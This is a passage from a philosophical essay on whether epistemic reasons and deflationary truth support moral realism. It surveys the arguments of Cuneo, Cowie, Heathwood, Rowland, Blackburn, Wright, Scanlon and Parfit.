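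Steinberger sets pluralism aside and assumes that at most one logic matters for norms. His distinction suggests that part of his view could survive without that assumption, because advice can vary with the logic a person has good reason to accept. But a single ideal for everyone's beliefs seems to need a single logic.

Blake-Turner and Russell's view makes it easiest to accept several logics, because a logic on their view contains no "ought" that could conflict with another logic's. Beall and Restall required a logic to be normative, which excluded a useless one in which everything follows from everything. Blake-Turner and Russell show that pluralists can exclude it in other ways, and think the best is to require a logic to serve people's epistemic goals. The four-step argument still applies to their view, because it requires only the goal of believing truths.

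Field is a pluralist for a different reason. He thinks that several sets of norms may serve our aims equally well, and that no fact determines which is correct. People who favour different logics still disagree, because they recommend different ways of managing beliefs, but their disagreement is not about any epistemic truth.

A realist about epistemic truths does better to accept Russell's account. Logic supplies the fact that Z follows from A and B, and a norm such as "Believe only what is true" supplies the "ought". Given that one norm, logic yields an epistemic truth for every valid argument. The realist must then explain why the norm holds. If people ought to believe truths only because they want to know things, or because true beliefs help them get what they want, the "ought" depends on those wants and is not categorical. If the norm applies to people whatever they want, it is the kind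 of truth that the sceptic doubts. Error theorists about reasons for belief can accept every logical truth. They can agree that the Tortoise's premises cannot be true unless Z is true, and still deny without contradiction that the Tortoise ought to believe Z.

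## Do truths about evidence and justified belief bring moral truths with them?

Scientists cannot choose a theory by logic and observation alone, because rival theories can each be consistent with all the observations so far. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Putnam gave the example of Alfred North Whitehead's 1922 theory of gravity. Like Einstein's theory, it accounted for the bending of starlight and the oddities of Mercury's orbit. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them. Putnam concluded that they had relied on judgements about what is simple, coherent and plausible, and that these are value judgements.

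Calling a theory plausible seems to be partly a recommendation. If so, nobody who accepts the results of science can dismiss values just because no instrument detects them. But these values concern what to believe, and a person could have excellent scientific judgement and no concern for other people. The values may not even be categorical, that is, binding on people whatever they want. Perhaps physicists prefer simple theories only because they want good predictions and simple theories have usually supplied them. To get from good science to ethics, one needs an argument that neither kind of value exists without the other.

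### From justified beliefs to wrong acts

Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) contains the best-known argument of this kind. According to a review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web*, Cuneo's moral facts are facts such as that something is wrong or unjust, and the epistemic ones are facts such as that something is justified or irrational. The core argument is short:

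1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

The fourth line seems to overlook relativists, who also think that some acts are wrong. Cuneo can defend it because he means facts as realists understand them, as he explains in 3:16 AM's *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*. But this makes the second line a stronger claim than it seems. Street can agree that wishful thinking is irrational while holding that such verdicts depend on our own attitudes, and Field can agree while holding that they express policies. Cuneo argues against them that anti-realism about justified belief has a very high "price tag".

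Cuneo defends the first line by pointing to features that moral and epistemic facts share, such as giving people reasons regardless of what they want. But a shared feature shows only that an objection to that feature applies to both. There might be no moral facts for a reason unrelated to belief. Richard Joyce, whose paper Cowie and Rowland summarise, thinks that the case against morality also draws on moral disagreement and on the links between morality, free will and desert. Evidence can support a belief whether or not anyone has free will. Cowie and Rowland reply that Joyce would have to show that morality is essentially connected to free will or desert, and that no error theorist has yet done so. Even so, the possibility of objections like Joyce's makes the first line hard to establish. Rutten (2010) also judged Cuneo's defence inadequate in *On Cuneo's Defence of the Parity Premise*.

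Most of the later debate therefore concerns a weaker argument, which is directed only at one popular case for the moral error theory. That case begins with the claim that if an act is wrong, there is a categorical reason not to do it. It then adds that there are no categorical reasons, because, in the words of the philosopher Richard Garner, "it is hard to make sense of a demand without a demander". The reply has two premises:

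1. Whatever is objectionable about categorical reasons for action is equally objectionable about categorical reasons for belief.
2. There are categorical reasons for belief.
3. So the objection to categorical reasons for action fails.

The second premise sounds like common sense. Given the statistics on how long people live, you should believe that you will die before your 120th birthday, however much you hope otherwise. If the argument works, error theorists lose one of their main arguments. But they may have others, and nobody has yet shown that anything is morally wrong.

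### A theory nobody has reason to believe

A moral error theorist can also deny that there are reasons for belief. Wittwer's *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt* sets out Cuneo's response, which is a dilemma. If there is an epistemic reason to believe the theory that there are no epistemic reasons, the theory is false. If there is no such reason, the theory may be true, but if it is, there is no reason to believe anything else either, including the moral error theory. Cosker-Rowland's *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* adds that denying epistemic reasons would leave us without knowledge, since a person who knows something is justified in believing it.

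Jonas Olson, Bart Streumer and Guy Fletcher have pointed out that the second half of the dilemma is not a contradiction, because a claim can be true even when nobody has a reason to believe it. For example, Julius Caesar may have died with an even number of hairs on his head, though nobody has any reason to believe that he did.

It is still odd to argue for a theory while denying that anyone has a reason to believe it, and Olson tries to explain what someone who does this is doing. According to Wittwer, Olson allows two kinds of reason that do not depend on anything categorical. One kind depends on what a person wants, so people who want true beliefs have a reason to follow the evidence. The other depends on a practice, as when a chess player has a reason to move a bishop diagonally. Error theorists can then offer their arguments to people who want to know the truth about ethics or who take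 part in the practice of inquiry.

Streumer goes further and argues that nobody can believe the error theory. On this view, to believe something we have to think there is a reason to believe it, so nobody can believe that there are no reasons at all. Streumer thinks this helps the theory, because it explains why the theory seems incredible without being evidence that it is false. A claim can be true even if a person cannot believe it at the time. For example, if you have no conscious thoughts under a general anaesthetic, you cannot consciously think that you have none.

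These replies show that an epistemic error theory need not refute itself, but they do not make it attractive. Cowie and Rowland note that Olson defended this strategy in 2014 but not in some later work, so his position may have changed. How much we would lose by accepting the theory depends mostly on whether we can deny that there are reasons for belief and still accept that there is evidence. If we can, we may still say that the fossils make it very likely that there were dinosaurs. We may even say that we know there were, as long as knowledge requires only evidence and not a categorical reason.

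### Evidence and reasons

Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, builds a general argument against the epistemic defence of ethics on this point. By evidence, Cowie means a relation of probability, in which one fact makes a claim more likely to be true. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Either categorical reasons for belief are something more than evidence, or they are nothing more than evidence.
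2. If they are something more, error theorists can accept the evidence and deny the reasons, so nobody can convince them that there are such reasons.
3. If they are nothing more, they are not mysterious, and the objection to moral reasons does not apply to them.
4. Either way, one of the two premises of the reply to the error theory fails.

Suppose a departure board shows that your train leaves at 8.25. Most people would say this gives you a reason to believe that it does, whether or not you want to believe it. Error theorists can agree that the board makes an 8.25 departure very likely, but deny that there is a further fact about what you have reason to believe. They already deny that torture is wrong, so this second denial is unlikely to embarrass them.

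Cowie uses trivial truths to argue that a reason for belief is something more than evidence. A glance at a lawn may give you good evidence that it has more than 5,000 blades of grass. But if you have no interest in the matter, and nothing useful would come of having an opinion, it isn't obvious that anything counts in favour of your having one. The evidence counts in favour of the claim's being true, which is different from counting in favour of your believing it. Cowie compares evidence to the law. In a country with unjust laws, there can be a legal reason to do something terrible but no genuine reason to do it. Similarly, evidence might give us a genuine reason to believe something only when we have a reason to form beliefs about that subject at all. On this view, evidence is like logical consequence as Gillian Russell understands it, which bears on what people should believe only when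 combined with some further norm.

Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, defends the opposite view, that a belief's being reasonable is just its being likely to be true given the person's evidence. It uses a version of Moore's open question test. Suppose you are convinced that pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, and you meet someone who thinks that pleasure in another person's pain is not good at all. You will think they are mistaken, but not that they misunderstand the word "good". But someone who agrees that Joe's sister has a daughter and denies that Joe is an uncle, because the child is a girl, doesn't understand the word "uncle".

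Heathwood compares these two people with Sally, who looks out of the window in the morning and sees that the streets are wet. She agrees that, given everything she knows, it very likely rained, but she denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe it. She sounds like the person who doesn't understand "uncle". She would make sense if she meant that the belief would make her miserable, but then she would be talking about her interests and not about whether the belief is justified. Heathwood concludes that "reasonable" and "likely given the evidence" express the same thing, whereas no non-moral description of an act means the same as calling it wrong. Heathwood is a moral realist of much the same kind as Cuneo, and does not welcome this result.

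Critics have looked for cases in which a fact makes something more likely without being a reason to believe it. Being in your office today makes it slightly more likely that you will die there today, but Cosker-Rowland denies that it is a reason to believe that you will. Heathwood answers that it is a reason, though a very weak one. If two people are both irrationally convinced that you will die in your office today, but one knows that you are there and the other knows that you will not be there at all, the second is more irrational. The first must therefore have had at least some reason for the belief.

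In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou object to Heathwood's contrast between ethics and epistemology. In one of their examples, as Heathwood reports it, a person walks past a small sign without noticing it, enters a room, and sees what appears to be a table. The sign says that the room contains a very lifelike painting of a table. It seems reasonable for this person to believe that there is a table, although the sign makes it unlikely. Cuneo and Kyriacou suspect that we can deal with such cases only by counting the evidence that a person *ought* to take into account, which would put a norm back into the analysis. Heathwood replies that a sign the person hasn't read is not part of their evidence. That seems right in this case, and it removes the need for the "ought".

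The reduction has more trouble with the kind of judgement that interested Putnam. By the rules of probability, if two theories make the observations equally likely, the observations don't change the ratio between the theories' probabilities. If Einstein's theory was three times as likely as Whitehead's before the observations, it was still three times as likely afterwards. So if physicists were right to think it more likely, that was partly because it was more likely to begin with. This problem is easy to miss in Sally's case, because she has a lifetime of experience with rain and streets. It is much less clear what could make one theory of gravity more likely than another before the observations, unless simpler theories are more reasonable to believe. In that case we would be explaining likelihood by reasonableness and not the other way round.

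Cowie considers a related objection, that probabilities are best explained as facts about how confident it is reasonable to be. He borrows Heathwood's answer that wet streets make it reasonable to be more confident that it rained *because* they make rain more likely. This is convincing about rain. For theories that fit the same observations, Heathwood could say either that there are further non-normative facts about how likely each theory was in advance, or that people start with different degrees of confidence and none is more reasonable than another. But the further facts would be as hard to discover as moral facts are said to be, and if no starting point is more reasonable than another, physicists who preferred Whitehead's theory would have made no mistake.

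### I have evidence, but no reason

Another reply to Cowie, in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, compares the strange-sounding remark "I have evidence that p but no reason to believe it" with G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Moore's sentence could easily be true, since people often fail to notice the rain, but it would be absurd to assert it. If it is equally absurd to acknowledge evidence and deny having a reason to believe, perhaps nobody can sincerely treat reasons for belief as optional in the way Cowie's comparison with the law suggests.

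The comparison with Moore doesn't help much here, because his sentence can be true. An error theorist could accept that nobody can comfortably say "I have evidence but no reason" and still think it is true of everyone. Streumer says much the same about the whole error theory. Perhaps the remark, unlike Moore's, is a contradiction, as Heathwood thinks Sally's is. But the obvious explanation would be that having evidence and having a reason are the same thing, and then Cowie will say that reasons for belief are harmless.

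So the remark is a problem for someone who denies that there are reasons for belief, but it does not support ethics unless those reasons are more than evidence. Cowie's lawn example suggests that they are, while Sally's remark suggests that they are not. Perhaps this is because evidence settles which belief would be reasonable if you had one, but not whether to have a belief on the subject. Reasons for having a belief at all would then seem to be more than evidence, but they also seem to depend on what a person cares about, so they are not the kind of reason that ethics needs.

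Cowie's argument still has a weak point in its second line, because whether there are categorical reasons for belief does not depend on whether error theorists will admit it. The philosopher Louise Hanson distinguishes a metaphysical reading of companions-in-guilt arguments from a dialectical one, and according to Cowie and Rowland she uses the distinction to answer an earlier argument of Cowie's. The distinction helps here too. On the metaphysical reading, as it is naturally understood, the argument is about what exists. If there is even one categorical reason for belief, then it is false that there are no categorical reasons. On the dialectical reading, the argument is meant to persuade an opponent, and it fails if the opponent can consistently reject the second premise.

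Many of the error theorists' recent successes are dialectical. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025), for example, concludes that the objections to giving up categorical reasons for belief will do little to motivate people who already reject them. This may be true, but most people have not rejected them. If someone is undecided about ethics but sure that the evidence about lifespans is a reason to believe something regardless of what they want, they don't need to adopt the error theorist's starting point. The important question for them is whether such a reason is anything more than evidence.

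### One relation or two

In 2014, before the argument about evidence, Cowie used a comparison with the indispensability argument for mathematics to support the charge that the two premises are in tension. Someone who believes in numbers because science needs them need not believe in every abstract object philosophers have described. Similarly, even if denying epistemic reasons would be self-defeating, that is no ground for believing in moral reasons.

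Cosker-Rowland answers that the cases differ. The usual version of the indispensability argument says we should believe *only* in what science needs, so if science does not need an object, that counts against it. No defender of epistemic reasons thinks we should believe only in reasons that it would be self-defeating to deny. This answers the comparison well, but a naturalist who believes only in what science needs will want to know why moral reasons should be an exception.

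Cosker-Rowland's main answer to the charge was that the two kinds of reason are a single relation. Part of the case for this comes from language. "Bank" has different meanings in "river bank" and "savings bank", and a sentence that uses it once for both, such as "The bank is muddy and charges high fees", sounds like a joke. But we can use "reason" once for both kinds without sounding like we are joking, as in "The fact that a woman is drowning and only you can save her is a reason to believe that she will die without your help and to save her."

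If truths about evidence and justified belief bring moral truths with them, moral reasons are only more examples of a kind of thing we already accept. Philosophers generally think that having more things of one kind is a much smaller fault in a theory than having more kinds. For example, someone who already believes in a hundred billion galaxies needs no special justification for believing in one more.

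Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with a child who correctly answers many questions about a remote island in the South Pacific, including how many people live there and what they like to eat. Normally we would assume that someone had told her. But if we somehow knew that there was no explanation, we should stop being surprised when she gets further questions about the island right, though we should still be sceptical of fortune tellers. Similarly, once we know that there are some categorical reasons, the strangeness of categorical reasons is no longer enough to make us doubt that there are others.

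The conclusion is reasonable but limited. The child's answers about the island are evidence about her next answer, so there are reasons for belief, but their existence does not make any particular moral reason likely. For comparison, the moon causes tides, so nobody can object to astrology by saying that objects in the sky never affect anything on Earth. Better objections to astrology remain. Similarly, Cosker-Rowland's argument removes the objection that categorical reasons are too strange to exist, but it does not show which ones exist.

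The argument also depends on reasons for belief being more than evidence. If Heathwood is right that they reduce to likelihood, and moral reasons do not reduce to anything, it is hard to see how the two could be the same relation. Cosker-Rowland and others think it would be arbitrary for categorical reasons to be reducible when they are reasons for belief and irreducible when they are reasons for action. Cowie suggests some explanations for the difference. On a view that goes back to Hume, people act only when a desire moves them, whereas evidence can change their beliefs regardless of what they want. So if a reason has to be able to motivate a person, reasons for action will depend on desires in a way that reasons for belief do not. Belief may also aim at truth, which makes evidence relevant to it, while actions seem to share no aim from which moral reasons would follow. Cowie presents these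 only as sketches, and the first assumes a theory of motivation that many moral realists reject.

### The careless doctor

Cuneo argues more directly that some facts are both moral and epistemic, because the two kinds of property are "ontologically entangled". If we need epistemic facts to theorise at all, and some of them are also moral, then we are already committed to some moral facts. In Lillehammer's terms, this would be an argument by entailment, not by analogy.

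If a doctor assures a patient that nothing is wrong without opening the test results on her desk, we might call her judgement careless or irresponsible. That criticism seems to apply both to how she formed her belief and to how she treated the patient. Similarly, a juror who dismisses a witness because of his accent ignores good evidence and is unfair to the witness.

Winokur (2017), in *Ontological Entanglement in the Normative Web*, argues that even if epistemic facts are indispensable, Cuneo's appeal to such facts is problematic and so does not justify moral realism. One difficulty is that each example seems to contain two separable claims, one epistemic and one moral. The doctor's belief was poorly supported by the evidence within her reach, and it was wrong of her to reassure the patient on that basis. The juror's belief went against the evidence, and it was unjust to treat the witness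 that way. An error theorist can accept the epistemic claim in each example and reject the moral one. To prevent this, Cuneo would need a case in which the epistemic claim could not be true unless the moral claim was.

Such a case may be possible. The doctor's belief may have been very likely on her evidence, because most of her patients are healthy. If we still call it unjustified, we are assuming that she should have looked at the results. She may have owed that to her patient, in which case the belief is unjustified because of a moral duty. Heathwood could answer that the belief was reasonable and that only the doctor's failure to open the envelope was wrong. This seems a fair description, although people who use "justified" more demandingly will not accept it.

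Even if some facts about justification are moral, an indispensability argument supports moral truths only if the moral facts are among the indispensable ones. A physicist who weighs Einstein's theory against Whitehead's needs to know which is better supported, and it is hard to see how that could depend on a duty to another person. So the facts that scientists most clearly need are the least likely to involve morality.

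### An error theory for morality alone

Error theorists who would rather keep reasons for belief can look for an objection that applies only to ethics. Wittwer thinks that Harman's complaint, that moral facts explain nothing, is one. In the version that Joyce and Olson have developed, it goes like this:

1. Moral facts play no part in the best explanation of why people have their moral beliefs.
2. If so, we should believe that there are no moral facts.
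3. So we should believe that there are no moral facts.

The second line of argument relies on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should deny the existence of anything we do not need for explanation. Epistemic facts may be as unnecessary for explanation as moral facts. Our ancestors survived by expecting the future to resemble the past because it did resemble the past, and saying that they also had a *reason* to expect this does not seem to explain anything more.

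Wittwer points out that if we replace "moral" with "epistemic" throughout the argument, it concludes that we should believe there are no facts about what we should believe. But the razor is itself a principle about what we should believe. Anyone who reasons this way has to accept an epistemic fact in order to conclude that they should believe there are none, and it is irrational to combine these attitudes. The moral version avoids this problem because the razor is not a moral principle. Wittwer concludes that epistemic facts are not companions in guilt here, since there is no plausible argument of this kind against them.

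The same point may protect mathematics. Comparing how many things two explanations require involves counting them, so an argument from the razor against numbers would seem to need numbers. This is less persuasive, because we can often see without counting that one explanation includes something that another leaves out, as with the apples and oranges.

Wittwer's argument creates two problems for error theorists. First, they have to treat the razor as a genuine norm. If it were only advice for people who want true beliefs, using it would not commit them to epistemic facts, and they could coherently argue against those facts. So they have to accept categorical reasons for belief, and they can no longer object to moral reasons on the ground that they are categorical. Second, they have to restrict the razor, because if epistemic facts exist but explain nothing, they are an exception to it. Error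 theorists then need to say why the exception covers facts about what to believe but not facts about what to do. They can answer that nobody can reason without relying on facts about what to believe, but Enoch says something very similar about deliberation and facts about what to do.

In *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* (2020), Rowland (the same philosopher as Cosker-Rowland) looks for a feature of morality that reasons for belief do not share. In an example from Stephen Darwall, Alice is standing on Beth's foot and hurting her. Darwall thinks Alice has two reasons to move. One is that pain is bad, which would be a reason even if nobody had the standing to complain. The other is that Beth is entitled to demand that Alice get off. Reasons of the second kind are called second-personal, and they depend on one person's authority over another. Promises also create them, since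 a friend you have promised to meet can insist that you come, or can release you from the promise.

Reasons for belief are not like this. The bones are a reason to believe that there were dinosaurs, whether or not anyone is entitled to demand that you believe it. Rowland then argues as follows:

1. If an act is wrong, there is a second-personal reason not to do it.
2. There are no second-personal reasons that hold independently of people's desires and conventions.
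3. So nothing is wrong, though there may still be categorical reasons for belief.

Rowland supports the first line by linking wrongness to blame. People who act wrongly are usually blameworthy, and blaming someone seems to consist of thinking that somebody had the right to demand that they act differently. This link also explains why keeping most of your income is not wrong even when giving away 70% of it would save lives. You have a strong reason to give, but nobody has the right to demand it of you.

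Rowland's earlier defence of ethics no longer applies at the second line. That defence relied on the claim that moral reasons add nothing new in kind, but second-personal reasons add a power to change what other people have reason to do just by commanding, consenting or promising. An army officer has such a power over the troops, but the rules of the army explain it. If Beth's authority over Alice does not come from any rules or conventions, it is a new kind of thing, and the examples of dinosaur bones and departure boards give us no reason to believe in it.

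Realists could deny that wrongness depends on anyone's authority to make demands. It seems wrong to torture an animal that nobody owns, yet it is hard to say who is entitled to demand that the torturer stop. Rowland's theory also removes less of ethics than the name "error theory" suggests. On this view Alice does nothing wrong by staying where she is, but the pain she is causing may still be a reason for her to move, whatever she wants, because that reason does not depend on Beth's authority.

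## Is truth so undemanding a notion that ethics has it as easily as mathematics?

Cuneo and his critics treat moral truth as something that takes a substantial argument to establish. If deflationists about truth are right, anyone who thinks that cruelty is wrong can reach it in one step. Deflationists hold that a simple schema captures everything important about truth:

"p" is true if and only if p.

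We can put any declarative sentence in place of p. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Frank Ramsey defended the idea in his contribution to Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He argued that someone who says "It is true that Caesar was murdered" is only saying that Caesar was murdered, and that people add the extra words for emphasis or style. He thought there was "really no separate problem of truth but merely a linguistic muddle", and that the hard problem was to explain what it is to judge or assert something.

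It is harder to do without "true" in a sentence like "Everything Smith says is true". We would have to say that if Smith says birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, that if Smith says snow is green, then snow is green, and so on for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains that deflationists like Horwich think we have the word "true" mainly because it lets us make such generalisations. In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) set out to give the full case for Ramsey's idea, which he thought nobody had yet made, and called his version minimalism.

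On this view, truth has no hidden nature. Any two mammals are mammals for a common reason, which has to do with their ancestry. But no common reason explains why "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" and "The earth revolves around the sun" are both true. The first is true because of Venezuela's political history, and the second because of the physics of the solar system.

Ethical truth now follows quickly:

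1. Cruelty is wrong.
2. "Cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty is wrong.
3. So "Cruelty is wrong" is true.

We get from 7 being prime to the truth of "7 is prime" by the same steps we use for an ethical claim, so in this sense ethics has truth as easily as mathematics does.

This causes trouble for expressivists who say that moral sentences are neither true nor false. By the schema, denying that "Lying is wrong" is true amounts to denying that lying is wrong. Denying that it is false seems to amount to denying that lying is *not* wrong, so anyone who denies both contradicts themselves. Expressivists could reply that the schema does not apply to moral sentences, but it is hard to see why not, since people assert them, deny them and use them in longer sentences.

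But the schema does not help anyone decide whether cruelty is wrong. Error theorists can accept the second line and reject both the first and the third. Someone who thinks cruelty is admirable can use the schema to conclude that "Cruelty is admirable" is true. Likewise in mathematics, Field accepts that "There is a number larger than 100" is true if and only if there is such a number, and he thinks there isn't one.

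The five-step argument still works for a deflationist, because a single truth about a prime number is enough to refute the claim that every truth is either observable or about physical things. But the conclusion is more modest than it sounds. To a deflationist, "There could be ethical truths" means something like "Perhaps cruelty is wrong, or lying is, or something else is", and even expressivists can agree with that.

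### Talking like a realist

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is the project of starting from expressivism and showing that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do. The hardest sentences to account for are those that seem to make morality independent of our attitudes, such as "Torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it". Blackburn takes this sentence to express the speaker's disapproval of torture, including torture in an imagined world where everyone approves of it. Similarly, on his view, people who say that they may be mistaken about eating meat are allowing that they might change their minds if they became better informed or more sympathetic.

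Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism uses plans. To think that Caesar should not have crossed the Rubicon is to plan not to cross it if one is ever in exactly Caesar's position. Nobody will be, but people can still make such plans, and one plan can rule out another much as one belief can contradict another. This helps Gibbard explain sentences such as "I wonder whether lying is wrong", which are a standard difficulty for expressivists, because the speaker may be undecided about whether to rule lying out.

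Blackburn and Gibbard can then use the schema to say that some moral claims are true. They explain why people make moral judgements by appealing to attitudes, plans and the usefulness of coordinating them, without assuming that people detect a fact of wrongness. So they can accept Harman's point that moral facts don't explain our moral beliefs and still call some of those beliefs true.

T. M. Scanlon objects that this leaves out what people are doing when they justify themselves. A review of Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* in the *New York Review of Books* gives the example of a driver who swerves a borrowed car to avoid a cat, crumples a fender against a tree, and tells the annoyed owner that saving the cat was a good reason to swerve. If this only expresses the driver's feelings about cats, the owner can reasonably ask why those feelings should matter. Scanlon thinks the driver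 is claiming something that holds independently of both of them. Blackburn could answer that the driver is talking about the cat, not anyone's feelings, and that quasi-realists can also say the reason holds whatever the two of them think.

Bruce Russell raises a related objection in his review of Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons*. He argues that expressivists can call a plan mistaken only by the standards of a higher plan, so they cannot make sense of a mistake in a person's highest plans, though such mistakes seem possible. Scanlon is unsure that all our judgements about reasons could be wrong, because he does not see how it could be a mistake to think that pain is generally something to avoid.

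### When everyone says "fact"

Ramsey's treatment of "true" also works for other words that realists use to state their view. We can say that "It is a fact that cruelty is wrong" and "Cruelty has the property of being wrong" mean only that cruelty is wrong, and that Ann *believes* cruelty is wrong if she is disposed to assert it sincerely. Quasi-realists can then agree that there are moral facts, that these do not depend on what anyone thinks, and that people know many of them. But these claims were supposed to define realism. In 2004 James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism, in which each word that might separate realists from expressivists becomes available to both.

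So deflationism makes it easy for ethical claims to count as true, and to the same extent makes their truth poor evidence for realism. If Blackburn and Enoch are equally entitled to say that "Cruelty is wrong" is true, its truth can't show which of them is right about ethics.

Dreier suggested looking instead at how each side explains what it is to have a moral belief. A realist will mention wrongness at some point in the explanation, just as anyone explaining what it is to believe that it's raining will mention rain. An expressivist will mention only things like attitudes and plans. This seems to be the right place to look, but the test needs refining, because error theorists also explain moral beliefs without relying on any actual wrongness, and they are not expressivists. We could say instead that realists and error theorists both think moral beliefs *represent* actions as wrong, whereas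 expressivists explain them in some other way. But a thorough deflationist will not use representation to explain any belief, including beliefs about rain, and would then count as an expressivist about everything.

It is also unclear where arithmetic falls. Numbers cause nothing, so one might explain what it is to believe that 7 is prime by describing how people count, divide and prove things, without mentioning the number 7. If that explanation is complete, mathematical belief looks rather like moral belief as expressivists understand it.

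### Truths that differ in other ways

Crispin Wright thinks that philosophers should accept that moral statements can be true, and should compare ethics with other subjects by looking at further features that some truths have and others lack. According to Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, anti-realists about ethics have always wanted to compare it unfavourably with subjects such as mathematics and physics, and in modern times they have usually done so by denying that moral statements are true.

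Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, agrees with deflationists that the schema is central to the concept of truth, and that a sentence can be true or false if it works on the surface like an assertion. But he denies that the schema is all there is to truth. One of his arguments is that truth and good support are different standards for assertions. Nobody has grounds for asserting that the number of stars is even, but this does not give anyone grounds for asserting that it is not even. By contrast, if it is not *true* that the number is even, then it is true that it is not even. He concludes that truth must be more than a device for generalising.

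Field and Horwich reply that the device is enough. Suppose Mary has good evidence that snow is green and says so. We can still criticise her assertion, because snow isn't green. We need the word "true" only to generalise, so that we can make the same criticism of all such assertions at once. This seems a good reply, but it doesn't refute Wright's main proposal, because we can describe his differences as differences between subjects rather than between kinds of truth. Three of them matter most here.

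In arithmetic, it seems, a claim could be true even though nobody could ever find out. Most people think that even the arithmetical questions our axioms leave undecided have answers, though constructive mathematicians disagree. It is harder to believe that eating meat might be wrong for a reason nobody could ever appreciate, however long and carefully they reflected.

Wright says that a subject exerts "cognitive command" if, leaving aside vagueness, any disagreement in it must be due to a shortcoming in how someone formed their belief, such as missing evidence or bad reasoning. If two people get different answers to a sum, at least one has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a joke is funny, it may be that neither has overlooked anything. Ethics is somewhere between the two, and people who disagree about ethics also tend to disagree about whether it is more like arithmetic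 or humor.

Wright's example of something that explains more than our beliefs about it is the wetness of some rocks. It explains why people believe that the rocks are wet, but also why a small child who touches them looks at its hands, why somebody slips, and why lichen grows there. Baker used the example of cicadas to argue that arithmetic explains more than our arithmetical beliefs, and Sturgeon used Hitler's depravity to argue the same for ethics.

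On these tests, the case for arithmetic is stronger than the case for ethics. But each test assumes something that the two sides dispute, and the one about disagreement has attracted the most criticism. Wright's *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (1994) answers several objections from Timothy Williamson, including that every subject with assertions passes this test trivially. Piazza's *Trivializing Cognitive Command* (2005) explains one way this could happen. When two people disagree about a claim, they usually also disagree about whether the available evidence supports it. At least one of them is then wrong about the evidence, which is a cognitive mistake. If this is right, even disagreements about jokes pass the test, so Wright needs a kind of mistake that we can identify without first deciding who is right about the joke.

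Blackburn doubts that this is possible for ethics. In *Comrades Against Quietism*, Wright (1998) quotes Blackburn's suggestion that we can decide whether a moral disagreement reveals a cognitive defect only by using the same considerations that make expressivism attractive. The test would then reflect the result of the debate without helping to settle it.

Williamson also complained that the idea of a "discourse", or subject, is too vague. Williamson's more recent paper on ethics uses the example "Four good nurses helped", which combines a number, an evaluation and a description. It would be odd if "true" meant something different for each part. Wright's tests can still work if we apply them to disputes rather than whole sentences. Two people who disagree about whether four good nurses helped may have counted differently or may have different standards for nurses, and we can ask separately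 whether each kind of dispute must involve a mistake.

### Standards of their own

Relaxed realists reject expressivism but agree with the quasi-realists that ethical truth does not need to correspond to a special region of reality. Ronald Dworkin's best-known argument is that denying moral truth is itself making a moral claim. If "It is not true that cruelty is wrong" just means that cruelty isn't wrong, a sceptic who says it is siding with people who see nothing wrong with cruelty. By Hume's law, only a moral argument could then establish the sceptic's conclusion, not claims about queerness or evolution.

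The weak point in Dworkin's argument is the assumption that the sceptic's conclusion is a moral one. Error theorists can treat wrongness as Streumer and Wodak treat spiritual impurity, and say that "Cruelty is not wrong" neither recommends nor permits anything. Hume's law then doesn't block their argument. Dworkin's argument does work against sceptics who conclude that, since nothing is wrong, people are entitled to be cruel.

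Scanlon offers a general theory of truth across subjects, or "domains", including science, mathematics and practical reasoning. He holds that questions in each are "properly settled by the standards of the domain that they are about", so long as the answers do not conflict with those of another domain. Belief in witches fails this condition because it conflicts with scientific claims about nature. Claims about numbers and reasons do not conflict with science, because the claim that science contains every truth is not itself part of science.

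If a car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel, the driver has a reason to turn it. Scanlon thinks it is confused to ask what in the world makes this a reason while refusing any answer that mentions reasons. His model is mathematics, where set theorists clarify what they mean by a member of a set, find axioms that seem clearly right, and see whether the consequences are acceptable. Scanlon thinks we can learn about reasons in the same way, though he expects less order there than in arithmetic and does not assume that every question about reasons has an answer. A domain can also fail by its own standards. In the nineteenth century William James and Henry Sidgwick tried to study communication with the dead scientifically, but arrived at nothing coherent.

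Derek Parfit took a similar view. He wrote that reasons exist "in a non-ontological sense", a phrase that *Why realists must reject normative quietism* (Wodak, 2016) examines critically. He too took mathematics as his model. He thought it was as true as anything could be that there are prime numbers greater than 100, without numbers being part of reality in the way stars are. Putnam called this "objectivity without objects".

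Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, warns that these philosophers do not share a single theory. Veluwenkamp (2017), in *Parfit's and Scanlon's Non-Metaphysical Moral Realism as Alethic Pluralism*, reads Parfit and Scanlon as holding that there is more than one kind of truth, and that only some kinds concern what reality contains. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh instead develops Parfit's view from the idea that necessary truths are trivial. If 7 would be prime however the world had turned out, then its being prime seems to require nothing of the world, and perhaps the same holds for the basic truths about reasons. An error theorist will reply that this assumes there are necessary truths about reasons, and that accepting arithmetic does not commit anyone to them.

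### Elves and counter-reasons

Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, press Scanlon on what a domain is. If there is only one domain, his view is no different from Quine's, on which a single set of standards settles what exists. If every concept has its own, there is a domain of apples and another of oranges, and the idea explains nothing. Scanlon also needs to say why science takes precedence over witchcraft when they conflict.

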